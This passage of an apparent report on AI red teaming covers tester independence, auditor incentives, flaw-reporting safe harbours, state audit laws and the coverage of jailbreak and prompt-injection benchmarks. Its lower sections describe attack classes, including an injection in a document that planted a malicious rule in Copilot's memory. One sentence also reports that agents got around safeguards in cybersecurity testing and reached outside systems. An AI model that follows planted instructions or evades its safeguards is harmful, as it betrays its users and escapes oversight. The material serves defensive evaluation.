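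Many of these gaps probably don't depend on whether the testers work for the developer. GPT-Red's lead over the human attackers came from queries, revision and training, all of which an outside group with enough computing power could use. Astra looked less secure against Gray Swan's attacks, probably because they differed from the ones in its training. An outsider's attacks are more likely to be unfamiliar, but a developer can get some of the same benefit by keeping one of its own attackers out of training. An outside collection of attacks loses this advantage once the developer trains on it.

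Access helps explain why OpenAI found new jailbreaks in Astra when the private organisations did not, but it doesn't explain AISI's success against GPT-5.6, since AISI knew no more about the safeguards than their developer did. Skill, persistence and the decision to search again after each repair are better explanations. None of these requires independence from the company, although an independent institute may find it easier to insist on another round of testing.

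A tester's position most clearly affects what counts as a failure. SecureBio chose which biological requests Sol should refuse, and the refusal rate it measured was far below OpenAI's own score for safe answers. The private organisations used OpenAI's criteria, so their clean result for Astra depends on the company's view of which jailbreaks matter.

It is unclear whether AISI found more because it was independent or because its experts were better. OpenAI could help answer this by giving its own human red-teamers the same task and access, and publishing how many hours they needed to find a new universal jailbreak after each repair.

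## Why does it matter who does the testing?

A tester can be independent of the developer in funding, in access to the system, or in freedom to publish. AISI doesn't depend on fees from OpenAI, but it can't attack an unreleased model unless OpenAI gives it access. An uninvited researcher doesn't need anyone's approval to publish, but usually sees much less of the system than a contractor does.

### Six questions about a tester

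A reader can check how independent a tester is by asking who pays, who picks the tester, who sets the scope, who controls access, who may publish, and who decides whether a weakness is fixed. The table shows the usual answers for four kinds of tester.

| Question | Internal team | Contractor under a confidentiality agreement | Government institute with voluntary access | Uninvited researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
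| Who pays? | The developer | The developer | The government | The researcher or their employer |
| Who picks the tester? | The developer | The developer | The institute picks its staff, and the developer decides whether to work with it | The researcher |
| Who sets the scope? | The developer | Mainly the developer | Both | The researcher |
| Who controls access? | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer, unless the model's files are public |
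| Who may publish? | The developer | The contractor, if the developer approves | The institute, within what it has agreed | The researcher |
| Who decides that a weakness is fixed? | The developer | The developer | The developer, though the institute may get to attack again | The developer, though anyone can try again on the released product |

On most of these questions, a contractor under a confidentiality agreement is closer to an internal team than to an uninvited researcher. Unlike an internal team, the contractor has other clients and can refuse a job. But even if no payment depends on the result, the contractor's chance of being hired again might.

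The developer controls access in all four cases. It decides which version an institute receives and can ban an outsider's account. This control can limit what a tester finds even if nobody interferes with the report. For example, AISI could not verify the final safeguards of GPT-5.5 because OpenAI gave it a misconfigured version, though nothing suggests that OpenAI did so deliberately.

The most important question depends on the claim. If a company announces that outside experts found no universal jailbreak, readers should ask who set the scope and how much access the experts had. If it says it has published everything the experts found, readers should ask whether the experts were free to contradict the company.

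### Conflict of interest

A developer that tests its own system has usually spent a lot of money on it and wants to release it. This can affect the result even if nobody lies. A manager can end the search for vulnerabilities early, leave a weak component out of scope, or decide that a finding isn't severe enough to delay the launch.

*Organization Matters* offers some direct evidence of such pressure. Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who attacked generative AI systems or worked closely with those who did. They included employees of technology companies, outsourced red teamers and university researchers. Eleven said red teaming began only after developers had built the software, and four said it started just before release. By then, a serious finding can require an expensive redesign and delay the launch.

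Outsourcing the work evidently did not free red teamers from pressure in two cases. One outsourced red teamer recalled that on the fifth day of testing, his boss hinted that the team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. Another described a test of weather prediction software in which his team got in through a back door and paused the sensors linked to the AI system. Managers were furious and ordered the team to stop its attacks. He said the defenders had no way to repair the flaw.

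Red teams could also be weak within the organisation. In one government project, six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers on the defending side. In another case, the whole red team consisted of part-time interns.

Seventeen interviews cannot show how common any of this is. Ren and colleagues found some participants through other participants, relied on participants' memories, and studied harmful content more than agent hijacking. But the interviews show how a test can produce a reassuring result without anyone falsifying data.

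The usual objection is that developers have their own reasons to be honest. A company that hides a weakness will look much worse if a criminal or a journalist discovers it, and it needs accurate results to fix its own product. Companies do publish unflattering findings. For example, much of what the public knows about AISI's jailbreaks of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 comes from OpenAI's own safety documents.

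But concealment damages a company's reputation only if somebody detects it, and outsiders rarely learn that a manager stopped a test on the fifth day. The penalty may also fall only on the worst offenders. An interviewee who worked on an e-commerce platform said her company aimed to be the second least compliant, because regulators were unlikely to single it out. She said it did not try to be the safest because that would drive customers away.

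Reputation can even make testers less honest. If the company under test chooses the tester, a tester known for leniency may win more business than one known for accuracy. Pollution auditors in India faced this incentive, and researchers measured the effect of removing it.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly audit. For the plants in the trial, a certified private firm visited three times a year, measured pollution, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. The plant chose and paid the auditor.

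This system already had formal safeguards. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and a new certificate every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its certificate for false reports. Yet plants in the trial's control group paid an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit. Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the sample, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

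The trial covered 473 plants, and chance decided which of them entered a reformed system.

| Feature | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chooses | Random assignment |
| Source of payment | The plant | A central pool |
| Fee | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees, fixed in advance |
| Repeat measurements | None that affected the auditor | Engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of readings without warning |
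| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, a fee between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

The colleges also took surprise measurements at a sample of control plants late in the second year to find out how much the auditors misreported under the usual system. In that group, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they presumably attracted less attention than very low readings would have. Under the reformed system, the share of false readings was 23 percentage points lower, a fall of about 80%.

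The plants responded by cutting pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants. Those plants had the most to lose from accurate reports, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time (15 of 34 in the second year). Duflo and colleagues still found the improvement when they compared each firm's reports under the two systems, so better auditors joining the reformed system don't explain it. Firms that could measure pollution accurately had been reporting it inaccurately for clients who chose and paid them.

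Duflo and colleagues also cite evidence from credit rating, another business in which the company being assessed often pays the assessor. At one rating agency, the internal surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than the business-oriented team that rated them. Differences between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades.

### How far does the trial transfer?

The trial tested all the changes together, so it can't show which one mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other, because higher pay achieves little if a plant can still bribe the auditor and nobody checks the readings, random assignment does little unless the fee covers an honest audit, and checks are a weak deterrent while auditors can still win business by being lenient. They found non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped further in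 the second year. They also caution that the results may not apply to other sectors or countries.

Contracted red teaming involves a similar commercial relationship, in which the developer picks the tester, pays the fee and can hire someone else next time. A price too low to cover a thorough test is also a warning sign in both fields. If a contractor charges for one day's work to search for universal jailbreaks, the buyer should expect only as much evidence as one day of testing can produce.

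Checking the tester's accuracy is much harder for AI. Two honest teams that measure the same chimney a few days apart should get similar readings, but two honest red teams may not. Suppose that a universal jailbreak takes either team ten hours to find on average, that the chance of success is the same in every hour, and that each team gets ten hours. The chance that the first team fails and the second succeeds is

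e⁻¹ × (1 − e⁻¹) ≈ 23%

If a developer or regulator treated every such disagreement as evidence that the first team was dishonest, it would often be wrong. To judge the team's honesty, it would have to compare many pairs of tests, or check things that depend less on luck, such as which version the team attacked, how long it worked and what it tried.

Another possible check is to plant a weakness. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal by Rahman, in which whoever hires a monitor secretly changes something at random and sees whether the monitor reports it. For an email assistant, this would mean disabling one safeguard in the test version and seeing whether the red team notices. If the team misses it, they may have been careless or unskilled. Finding it shows that they at least looked in that place, though they could still miss other weaknesses.

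The incentives also differ. An accurate audit exposed a polluting plant to penalties and brought it little benefit, whereas an accurate private report lets an AI developer fix a weakness before criminals use it. The conflict of interest is therefore likely to be weaker in private tests meant to find weaknesses than in tests that decide whether a launch goes ahead or what the company tells the public.

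Random assignment also needs a large pool of testers. In Gujarat, 34 audit firms were working in the second year of the trial. OpenAI relied on four private organisations and AISI for its external search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, and few other teams may have the skills for such work. If a regulator assigned testers at random from a much wider pool, they might be less biased but also less skilled.

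The trial is strong evidence that the way a client hires and pays testers can corrupt them, even when they are competent. It doesn't show how large the effect is in AI testing, where nobody has run a comparable experiment.

### Shared blind spots

An internal team can be honest and still miss what its colleagues missed. A university researcher interviewed for *Organization Matters* said that red teamers who know how the developers trained a model tend to look for bugs along the same lines. They become less creative and fall into what he called the defenders' trap. Similarly, an outside expert said his manager told the red team not to use attacks already documented online, on the assumption that the engineers had fixed them. The test therefore could not reveal whether any of those attacks still worked.

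Suppose, with invented numbers, that an internal team misses 10% of a system's serious weaknesses and an outside team misses 30%. If their misses are unrelated, both teams miss only 3%. If the outside team misses everything the internal team missed, that figure is 10%, and the second test has found nothing new. A weaker outside team that tests differently from the internal team can therefore find more new weaknesses than a stronger one that tests the same way.

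None of the six questions fully captures this benefit. A contractor may hire people who used to work for the developer, and a government institute may recruit from the same laboratories. These testers would be financially independent but might still think of the same attacks as the developer's own staff.

Some organisers have invited the public to test AI systems, to get a different view. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes three such exercises from late 2024. It argues that in-house teams may know too much about what they test, may lack diversity, and may rely on the developer's list of harms instead of one that users would write.

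The first exercise ran online as part of a pilot by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Any adult living in the United States could enrol, and 457 did. They attacked three language models in everyday roles, trying to get harmful food advice from a meal planner, false or nonsensical plans from a travel adviser, and spoilers from a film and television guide.

For the second exercise, the organisers chose a team from the 30 highest scorers and brought them to a security conference. The team split in two and attacked office software from four companies that had applied to take part. They looked for six categories of failure taken from NIST's list of generative AI risks. They also assessed whether that list was useful for red teaming, which gave them some say over the method. The third exercise, with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, tested for cultural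 and linguistic bias across nine countries and languages.

Kennedy and colleagues conclude that public exercises can deliver meaningful results, and that most states or regions developing AI could adopt them. They report that the Singapore exercise produced data for new test benchmarks and identified areas that the government is now pursuing. However, they give no attack success rates and no comparison with an in-house team testing the same systems. Several of them work for Humane Intelligence, the nonprofit that ran the exercises, and one works for the Singapore authority. Their paper is therefore better evidence that such exercises are practical than that the public finds weaknesses insiders miss. It is also hard to run a public exercise without someone choosing the goals in advance. Participants in the first exercise invented the attacks, but NIST had written the scenarios.

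Microsoft has one of the oldest in-house AI red teams. In July 2026 it described an External Red Team Alliance with universities, researchers and regional experts to identify emerging risks and improve testing (Siva Kumar, 2026, *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*). Its interest in outside partners, despite its own experience, suggests that it sees gaps in what its staff can cover.

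The main objection to external testing is that outsiders don't know the system well enough. They may spend days rediscovering what any engineer at the company could have told them, or overlook a component because they don't know it exists. OpenAI's own team found new jailbreaks in GPT-6 Astra, while four outside organisations with less access found none that met OpenAI's criteria.

A developer can answer much of this objection by sharing information but letting the testers choose the attacks. AISI read OpenAI's internal policies and its monitor's reasoning, but still decided for itself how to attack. However, testers who learn how the defenders think may start to think like them. To reduce this risk, a developer can have one outside group start without inside information and give another group full documentation. The first group is more likely to try something unexpected, and the second can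 trace a weakness further into the system.

### Credibility to people outside

The developer's staff know how hard they tried to break the system, but a customer, insurer or regulator who reads the test result does not. A serious internal test and a half-hearted one can produce the same sentence in a safety document.

A pass can be weaker evidence of security when the developer controls the report, even if the test was just as good. Suppose that half of all systems are secure enough for some purpose, and that a careful and honest tester passes 95% of the secure systems and 20% of the insecure ones. If a system passes, the chance that it is secure is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.20), or about 83%. Now suppose the reader thinks there is a one in four chance that the tester passes everything because the developer controls the report. The chance that a passing system is secure then falls to about 71%.

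Independence doesn't help if the tester is incompetent. Suppose the reader fully trusts a tester who lacks the skill to break most insecure systems and so passes 60% of them. A pass then means the system has only a 61% chance of being secure. On these invented numbers, a skilled tester who may be biased is a better choice than an honest but unskilled one.

Competence and independence therefore need separate checks. The Gujarat auditors had the required qualifications, but their reports were unreliable until the terms of their work changed. The organisers of the conference exercise screened for skill by inviting only people who had scored well in an earlier round. A red team could likewise show its skill on systems with known weaknesses before anyone relied on its failure to break a new one.

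It also matters whether the tester can publish its own report, including its methods and what it didn't have time to test, because readers can then judge the quality of the work. If they have only a developer's summary saying that "external experts" tested the model, they have to trust both the experts and the summary.

### Protecting people who attack in good faith

Uninvited researchers are the most independent testers in the table and have the least protection. Attacking a product may break its terms of use, and the company can respond with an account ban or a lawsuit. Many countries also have criminal laws against unauthorised access to computers. Persuading a chatbot to break its own rules may carry little risk of prosecution, but the risk is much greater for a researcher who hijacks an agent and reaches another person's files.

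A safe harbour is a promise not to punish research that follows stated rules, such as using only test accounts, stopping on reaching private data, and reporting the flaw. It must cover both lawsuits and account bans to be useful. Bans are a particular problem because monitoring that stops criminals who keep trying jailbreaks will also stop researchers who do the same, unless the company can tell them apart.

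A company can promise not to sue outside testers, but that promise doesn't bind a prosecutor or another company whose website an agent damages during the test. A law could protect testers more broadly, but it would have to define good faith narrowly enough that a thief could not claim to be a researcher after being caught.

Reporting a flaw also carries risks. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run by developers, security bodies and public databases. Only three allow anonymous reports. Of the four channels run by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, only Anthropic's does. Nine of the 12 allow public disclosure, and eight coordinate with other organisations. Longpre and colleagues also found that many researchers did not know about their reporting options, including the channels at OpenAI and Anthropic.

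In a few cases, good intentions may not protect a researcher from the law. Longpre and colleagues single out strict liability, where the law punishes an act whatever its purpose, and the main example is child sexual abuse material. A researcher who discovers that a model can produce it could break the law by keeping or sending the evidence, yet only one of the 12 systems comes with guidance on what to do.

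Scope rules create further gaps. Google defines four categories of prompt attack, but its vulnerability programme accepts only three, and content violations go to other channels. A researcher who finds a flaw that affects several companies usually has to report it to each one separately. Longpre and colleagues designed FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting system, after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations. It lets a researcher fill in one form and send it to several recipients, or keep the report and distribute it themselves. The system makes reporting less work and allows anonymity, but it cannot give researchers legal immunity.

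### What the law requires

Lawmakers have started to demand outside scrutiny of AI companies. MLex (2026) links this demand to OpenAI's disclosure that its agents got around safeguards during cybersecurity testing and reached outside computer systems. It reports that policymakers increasingly don't want companies to assess their own safety.

Illinois has gone furthest of the American states compared here. Its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). The main duties in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 2028, these companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and hire a third party each year to audit their compliance.

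| Law | Status | Role of outsiders | Does it require adversarial security testing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed in July 2026, with audits from 2028 | An annual audit by a third party with no financial interest in the developer | The framework and audit rules don't mention it |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted in September 2026, with a registry by 2029 | Auditors must register and meet standards of independence | No, it regulates auditors |
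| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act | Both enacted | Large developers describe how they use third parties | Neither requires an outside audit, and developers describe their own use of third parties |

The six questions show where the Illinois auditor is independent and where it is not:

- The developer picks and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result.
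- The law sets the scope, but much of what the auditor checks is a framework that the developer writes.
- The auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the work. The developer may restrict note-taking and copying, or require the auditor to read documents on its premises.
- The developer publishes a summary and a copy of the audit report, with redactions. It may remove trade secrets and security details, and must describe and justify what it removes as far as those concerns permit.
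- The auditor can recommend improvements, but the audit rules give it no power to decide whether the developer has made them.

The auditor must also show that it is competent, which includes having access to people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models.

These terms are stronger than those in the other two states. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the California and New York provisions on third parties as a self-described policy commitment rather than an audit mandate. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, New York's legislature had also passed an audit requirement originally, but it was dropped during months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry.

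The Illinois audit differs from a red-team test because the auditor doesn't have to attack the system to check whether the developer followed its framework. The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of its mitigations. If the developer promises outside red teaming before each release, the auditor can ask for proof that it took place, whether the developer promised ten weeks or two days.

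The law also focuses on very large harms. The Illinois General Assembly defined catastrophic risk as a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, including help with weapons of mass destruction, autonomous cyberattacks and loss of control. A test of safeguards against biological misuse could fall within a developer's framework, but an email assistant that sends one user's tax documents to a stranger would be far below the threshold. The act also lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to the state, but a jailbreak that a researcher finds before anyone is harmed would not normally count as one.

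California's AB 1405 regulates AI auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must set up a public registry by 1 January 2029, and from then on only registered auditors may offer the AI audits that the law covers. They may not seek or accept a job with a company while auditing it, or audit a company if a financial or business tie would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Anyone can report misconduct, and an auditor can lose its registration for a violation. The law also forbids registered auditors from retaliating against their own employees for certain whistleblowing, but this does not protect a researcher who attacks a product uninvited.

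MLex describes AB 1405 and a companion measure, SB 813, as infrastructure for future audit requirements. SB 813 establishes a framework for independent verification organisations. AB 1405 could make a red team's business ties easier to discover if its work counts as a covered audit. CalMatters' summary of AB 1405 doesn't mention any test of whether an auditor can break into a system.

Gujarat had certificates, limits on repeat business and penalties for false reports before the trial, but 29% of readings in the control group were still false. The Illinois rules on payment go further than a ban on outright bribes, but a developer that dislikes a strict auditor can still look for a more lenient one the following year. A state could reduce that incentive by assigning auditors from a registry, paying them from a common fund, and having a random sample of their work checked again. It would also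 have to require someone to send hostile messages to an email assistant to find out whether the assistant resists them.

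## How do evaluators judge the coverage of an attack catalogue?

A developer usually builds an attack suite from an attack catalogue, which is an organised list of attack classes. If the catalogue for an email assistant leaves out a class of hostile message, running more attempts won't show how the assistant handles that class. Coverage is how much of the relevant attack space a catalogue or test has exercised. To express coverage as a percentage, an evaluator has to divide the attack space into parts and count them.

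### How researchers sort attacks

Evaluators can classify most attacks by how they work, where they enter, which part of the system they act on, and what the attacker wants. In the tax-document example, the mechanism is an instruction posing as a legitimate request, the entry point is the body of an email, the target is the assistant's choice of actions, and the goal is to steal data. The email that made OpenAI's agent send a resignation letter had the same entry point but a different goal. Changing one of these four features can be enough to get past a defence. For example, a filter that scans only emails will miss the same instruction in a calendar invitation.

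Researchers divide up the mechanisms in several ways:

- *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) sorts jailbreaks by the weakness in the model's training that they exploit, and puts attacks that exploit several weaknesses in a "mixed" class.
- *Guarding the Guardrails* uses seven families of jailbreak strategy, including impersonation, persuasion and obfuscation.
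- Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, sort attacks by the layer of defence that they get around.
- *SoK* (2026) introduces PIAtlas, a taxonomy of prompt injections based on how the attacker constructs the text. Its six classes correspond to six decisions that a model makes about a text, such as what it says, who it comes from and whether there is a good reason to comply.

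The best way to sort attacks depends on the purpose. Sorting them by defence layer helps a developer decide what to repair, while sorting them by how they are built makes it easier for an attacker model to write a new attack from the description of a class.

A catalogue also needs rules for borderline cases. Iyer and colleagues classify attacks by whether they succeed through what the model writes or what it does, so a harmful answer counts as a bypass of safety training and an unauthorised action counts as hijacking. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) assigns each attack to exactly one class, according to its dominant mechanism, so that one attack can't count towards several classes.

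This rule has a drawback, because real attacks often combine mechanisms. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) reports that the typical injection template in the PIAtlas research spans two classes and three techniques. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) instead allows several labels for each threat. This keeps more information, but a developer could claim wide coverage based on a few attacks with many labels.

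Even with rules, people disagree about which category an attack belongs in. Two annotators who sorted the same 115 attacks for Iyer and colleagues chose the same broad category 86.1% of the time. Small differences in coverage between two suites may therefore reflect only how people sorted the attacks.

### Why the number of prompts says little

Suppose a catalogue for an email assistant lists 10 techniques, 5 entry points (such as emails, attachments and calendar invitations) and 4 goals (such as stealing data and deleting files). An evaluator can measure coverage in three ways. Marginal coverage is the share of listed items that appear in at least one attack. Pairwise coverage is the share of pairs of items from different lists that appear together in at least one attack. Combination coverage is the share of complete combinations of a technique, an entry point and a goal that appear in at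 least one attack.

There are 10 × 5 × 4 = 200 complete combinations. The number of pairs is

(10 × 5) + (10 × 4) + (5 × 4) = 110

Each attack covers three of these pairs: technique and entry point, technique and goal, and entry point and goal. Ten attacks can therefore cover at most 30 pairs, even if together they include every item on every list.

| Suite | Marginal coverage (19 items) | Pairwise coverage (110 pairs) | Combination coverage (200 combinations) |
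|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 rewordings of one attack | 3 (16%) | 3 (3%) | 1 (0.5%) |
| 10 well-chosen attacks | 19 (100%) | 30 (27%) | 10 (5%) |
| 50 well-chosen attacks | 19 (100%) | 110 (100%) | 50 (25%) |

The suite of 10,000 prompts has the lowest coverage on every measure. It may still be useful, because it gives a precise success rate for one kind of attack and shows whether the wording affects that rate.

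Covering all 50 pairs of technique and entry point takes at least 50 attacks, because each attack contains only one pair. Pairs matter because a defence may work for one entry point and fail for another. Suppose a filter decodes disguised text in emails but not in attachments. A suite that uses disguised text only in emails and plain text only in attachments covers both techniques and both entry points but misses this weakness.

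Some combinations are impossible for a given system. An assistant that keeps no memory between sessions can't store a malicious rule for later, so an evaluator should leave that class out of the total. The developer should list the combinations it leaves out, because it could raise its reported coverage by wrongly declaring awkward ones impossible.

### Which combinations have benchmarks tested?

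Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, measured pairwise coverage for nine public benchmarks of indirect prompt injection. They describe each attack by nine properties with two possible values:

1. The system treats the source as trusted or untrusted.
2. The attack is in one piece or split across several texts.
3. The user can see the text or it is hidden.
4. A person can read it directly or has to decode it.
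5. It takes effect unconditionally or only under a stated condition.
6. It leaves the agent's stored memory and settings alone or changes them.
7. It concerns the user's topic or something else.
8. It changes the agent's actions or only the content of its messages and tool calls.
9. It lets the user's task finish correctly or disrupts it.

These labels depend on the attack, the system and the user's request. For example, "Send the completed report to the address below" is an attack if the user asked for a summary, but legitimate if the user asked the agent to follow the document's instructions.

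The largest benchmark, LLMail-Inject, contains 208,095 unique attacks from a public competition against an email assistant. Chang and colleagues classified the competition's four scenarios instead of the individual attacks, because the scenarios fixed the attacker's goal and the intended effect. This probably understates the variety of techniques, since competitors had good reason to try different ones. But it does show that a benchmark can contain over 200,000 attacks and still not test goals that the organisers left out.

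Most benchmarks concentrate on attacks that are visible, in one piece, readable and unconditional, and that do not alter the agent's memory. Nine properties with two values each give 144 pairs of values from different properties. Together, the nine benchmarks miss 19 of these pairs (13%). They miss 15 of the 36 pairs that combine two less common values (42%).

A publicly documented attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot combined such properties. A document about Albert Einstein contained a planted instruction. Copilot summarised the document as requested and asked whether the summary had helped. Any yes or no from the user then caused it to store a malicious rule in its memory, which affected later conversations. The attack was conditional and changed the agent's memory. Because it also let the user's task finish, a check that the user got a good summary would not have caught it.

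Chang and colleagues also tested whether filling a gap can change a result. They ran 40 cases from AgentDojo, the benchmark of office tasks, against GPT-5.6 Luna, and all 40 attacks failed. They then had a language model rewrite each case so that the attack depended on a condition, stayed on the user's topic and changed only content. Seven of the 40 rewritten attacks (17.5%) succeeded. By the rule of three, the original 40 failures give an upper bound of about 7% on the success rate, but that bound applies only to attacks like the original ones.

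Added defences gave mixed results on the new cases. One attack succeeded against CaMeL, which separates planning from untrusted text, but the agent completed 27.5% of the users' tasks. Three attacks succeeded against PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and remove injected instructions, and the agent completed 90% of the tasks.

The experiment was small, and its design probably made the contrast larger. Chang and colleagues chose Luna partly because it had resisted all 40 original attacks. The rewriting model could also change the user's task, so the three properties may not explain all of the difference. Still, the result shows that a system can resist every attack tested in one region of the attack space and fail against a substantial share of those in another.

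### What six benchmarks leave empty

Iyer and colleagues at the security company Palo Alto Networks took a broader view that also included jailbreaks. They started with 932 research papers from 2023 to 2026. A language model extracted 6,366 mentions of attacks, and merging duplicates reduced these to 2,521. One well-known attack had 29 names in 376 papers, so counting names would have greatly exaggerated the variety of attacks.

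They then sorted the attacks into a taxonomy of 507 classes and arranged the classes in a grid by the attacker's aim and the type of technique. Each cell below gives the number of attack classes it contains. Bold marks the cells that Iyer and colleagues count as at least partly covered by public benchmarks.

| Aim | Overriding instructions | Persuasion | Disguised text | Images and other media | Indirect injection | Model internals |
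|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful output | **78** | **108** | **125** | **53** | 0 | 13 |
| Hijacked actions | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | **45** | 0 |
| Stolen information | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | **0** | 13 |
| Disrupted service | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

HarmBench, a jailbreak benchmark, covers the four bold cells in the top row. InjecAgent and AgentDojo both cover the two bold cells under indirect injection. Three more jailbreak benchmarks (AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT) cover no additional cells. Together, the six benchmarks cover at most 6 of 24 cells, or 25%.

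The coverage figure depends heavily on whether evaluators count cells or classes. The covered cells contain about 80% of the 507 classes, because researchers have studied jailbreaks so heavily. Iyer and colleagues prefer to count cells because they think the number of classes reflects research attention more than danger. But that method gives a cell with one class the same weight as a cell with 125. Readers need both figures to see that the benchmarks cover the most-studied attacks and miss most other cells.

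The grid is also inconsistent, because Iyer and colleagues count the theft of information by indirect injection as covered although none of their 507 classes falls in that cell. They probably sorted such attacks under hijacked actions, since the agent has to act to leak the data. Without the empty cells, the benchmarks cover 5 of 19 cells, or 26%, so the overall result hardly changes.

The most practical finding is that the bottom row of the grid is empty. None of the audited benchmarks tests whether an attacker can disrupt a service or run up its owner's bill, although one published attack made a model generate 46 times as many tokens, the units of text that providers usually charge for. Companies may test this privately, and other public benchmarks may cover it. For this grid, the audit gives an upper bound on the gap, not a lower bound as Iyer and colleagues call it, because adding more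 benchmarks could only fill empty cells.

Baek and colleagues found a similar imbalance for AI agents. They used 66 studies to map known threats and compared the map with 22 studies that had carried out attacks and released materials such as code. Most of the attacks targeted the prompt, memory or tools of a single agent. Fewer targeted groups of agents or interactions between agents and people, and fewer unfolded over a long time. Baek and colleagues stress that these gaps describe the studies they selected and may not exist in the whole field.

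### Classes tried and classes broken

Damianakis and Psounis use a catalogue, PIAtlas, to direct their attacks. For each test scenario, their program AutoPI has a language model write an injection for each of 132 sub-techniques in PIAtlas. AutoPI can then revise the injections that fail. They report how many classes, techniques and sub-techniques produced at least one successful injection.

The table gives their results for AgentDojo's scenarios with Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model, as the target. PIMiner and Climbing the Hill are attackers from other research groups.

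| Attacker | Scenarios broken | Classes with a success (of 6) | Techniques (of 34) | Sub-techniques (of 132) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo's fixed attack | 10.4% | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 6 | 22 | 48 |
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1% | 6 | 21 | 38 |
| AutoPI, revising the fixed attack | 68.2% | 5 | 20 | 35 |
| AutoPI, working through the catalogue | 42.9% | 6 | 31 | 78 |

Climbing the Hill broke about twice as many scenarios as AutoPI did when working through the catalogue, but it used fewer techniques. More than 99% of its successes included a claim of authority. A developer that saw only these attacks might fix that weakness and miss ten other techniques that work. The rival attackers' technique counts come from longer runs than their success rates do, which if anything makes AutoPI's lead in variety more impressive.

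AutoPI had an advantage because Damianakis and Psounis scored its attacks with the same taxonomy they had used to generate them. To limit this bias, they labelled every attacker's successes from the text alone. They also compared equal samples of 98 successes, which narrowed AutoPI's lead over PIMiner to 22.9 techniques against 20.4. On a measure of variety that uses no taxonomy, PIMiner matched or beat AutoPI across all scenarios but trailed it on those that the fixed attack could not break.

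The share of attack classes with at least one successful attack does not measure coverage, because a class scores zero both when the system resisted every attack in it and when nobody tried it. For a developer testing its own system, a low share is good news only if the attacker tried every class with enough effort. Evaluators therefore need both the share of classes tried and the share broken.

Measured coverage also depends on the level of detail at which evaluators count it. AutoPI broke only 6 of 97 scenarios against Claude Haiku 5.5, a more robust model. Those six successes covered 5 of the 6 classes (83%), 9 of the 34 techniques (26%) and 10 of the 132 sub-techniques (8%).

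### A benchmark that states its gaps

MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, takes a more cautious approach to jailbreaks. Its taxonomy has eight categories and 17 detailed mechanisms, which MLCommons (2026) sorts into three tiers. The benchmark reports Tier 1 results, while Tiers 2 and 3 are for broader research. This keeps the benchmark small enough to repeat and leaves room in the taxonomy for attacks that aren't ready for it.

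For version 1.0, Maple and colleagues implemented 12 attacks, with at least one from each of the eight categories. They say that these do not cover every mechanism or every variant of an attack. They left one attack out of the results because of a limitation in their automated evaluator. Since each attack belongs to one mechanism, the results cover at most 11 of the 17 mechanisms, or 65%.

In one benchmark's tests of eight open-weight models, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% without jailbreaks to 18.65% with them. The benchmark uses single text prompts and excludes conversations over several turns, images and agents that use tools, so a good score would be weak evidence of an email assistant's resistance to hostile emails.

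### MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP lists

Developers can also start from catalogues that security practitioners already use. MITRE ATLAS is a public knowledge base of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. OWASP, a software security nonprofit, publishes a top ten of risks for applications built on language models. Prompt injection has been first on that list since it began in 2023. OWASP also runs a separate initiative on agent security. Baek and colleagues describe ATLAS and OWASP's work on agents as operational threat knowledge, meant to support threat modelling and security assessment.

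These catalogues give developers a shared vocabulary and help them avoid overlooking well-known threats. They are not attack suites, and they don't set a number of attempts, provide a judge or produce an attack success rate. A top ten also leaves out some risks by design. A developer that says it "covers the OWASP Top 10" may have run thousands of adaptive attacks for each risk, run one old prompt for each, or only discussed the risks in a meeting. Baek and colleagues make the general point that a framework can list a threat that nobody has systematically tried against a working agent.

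### What to ask about a catalogue

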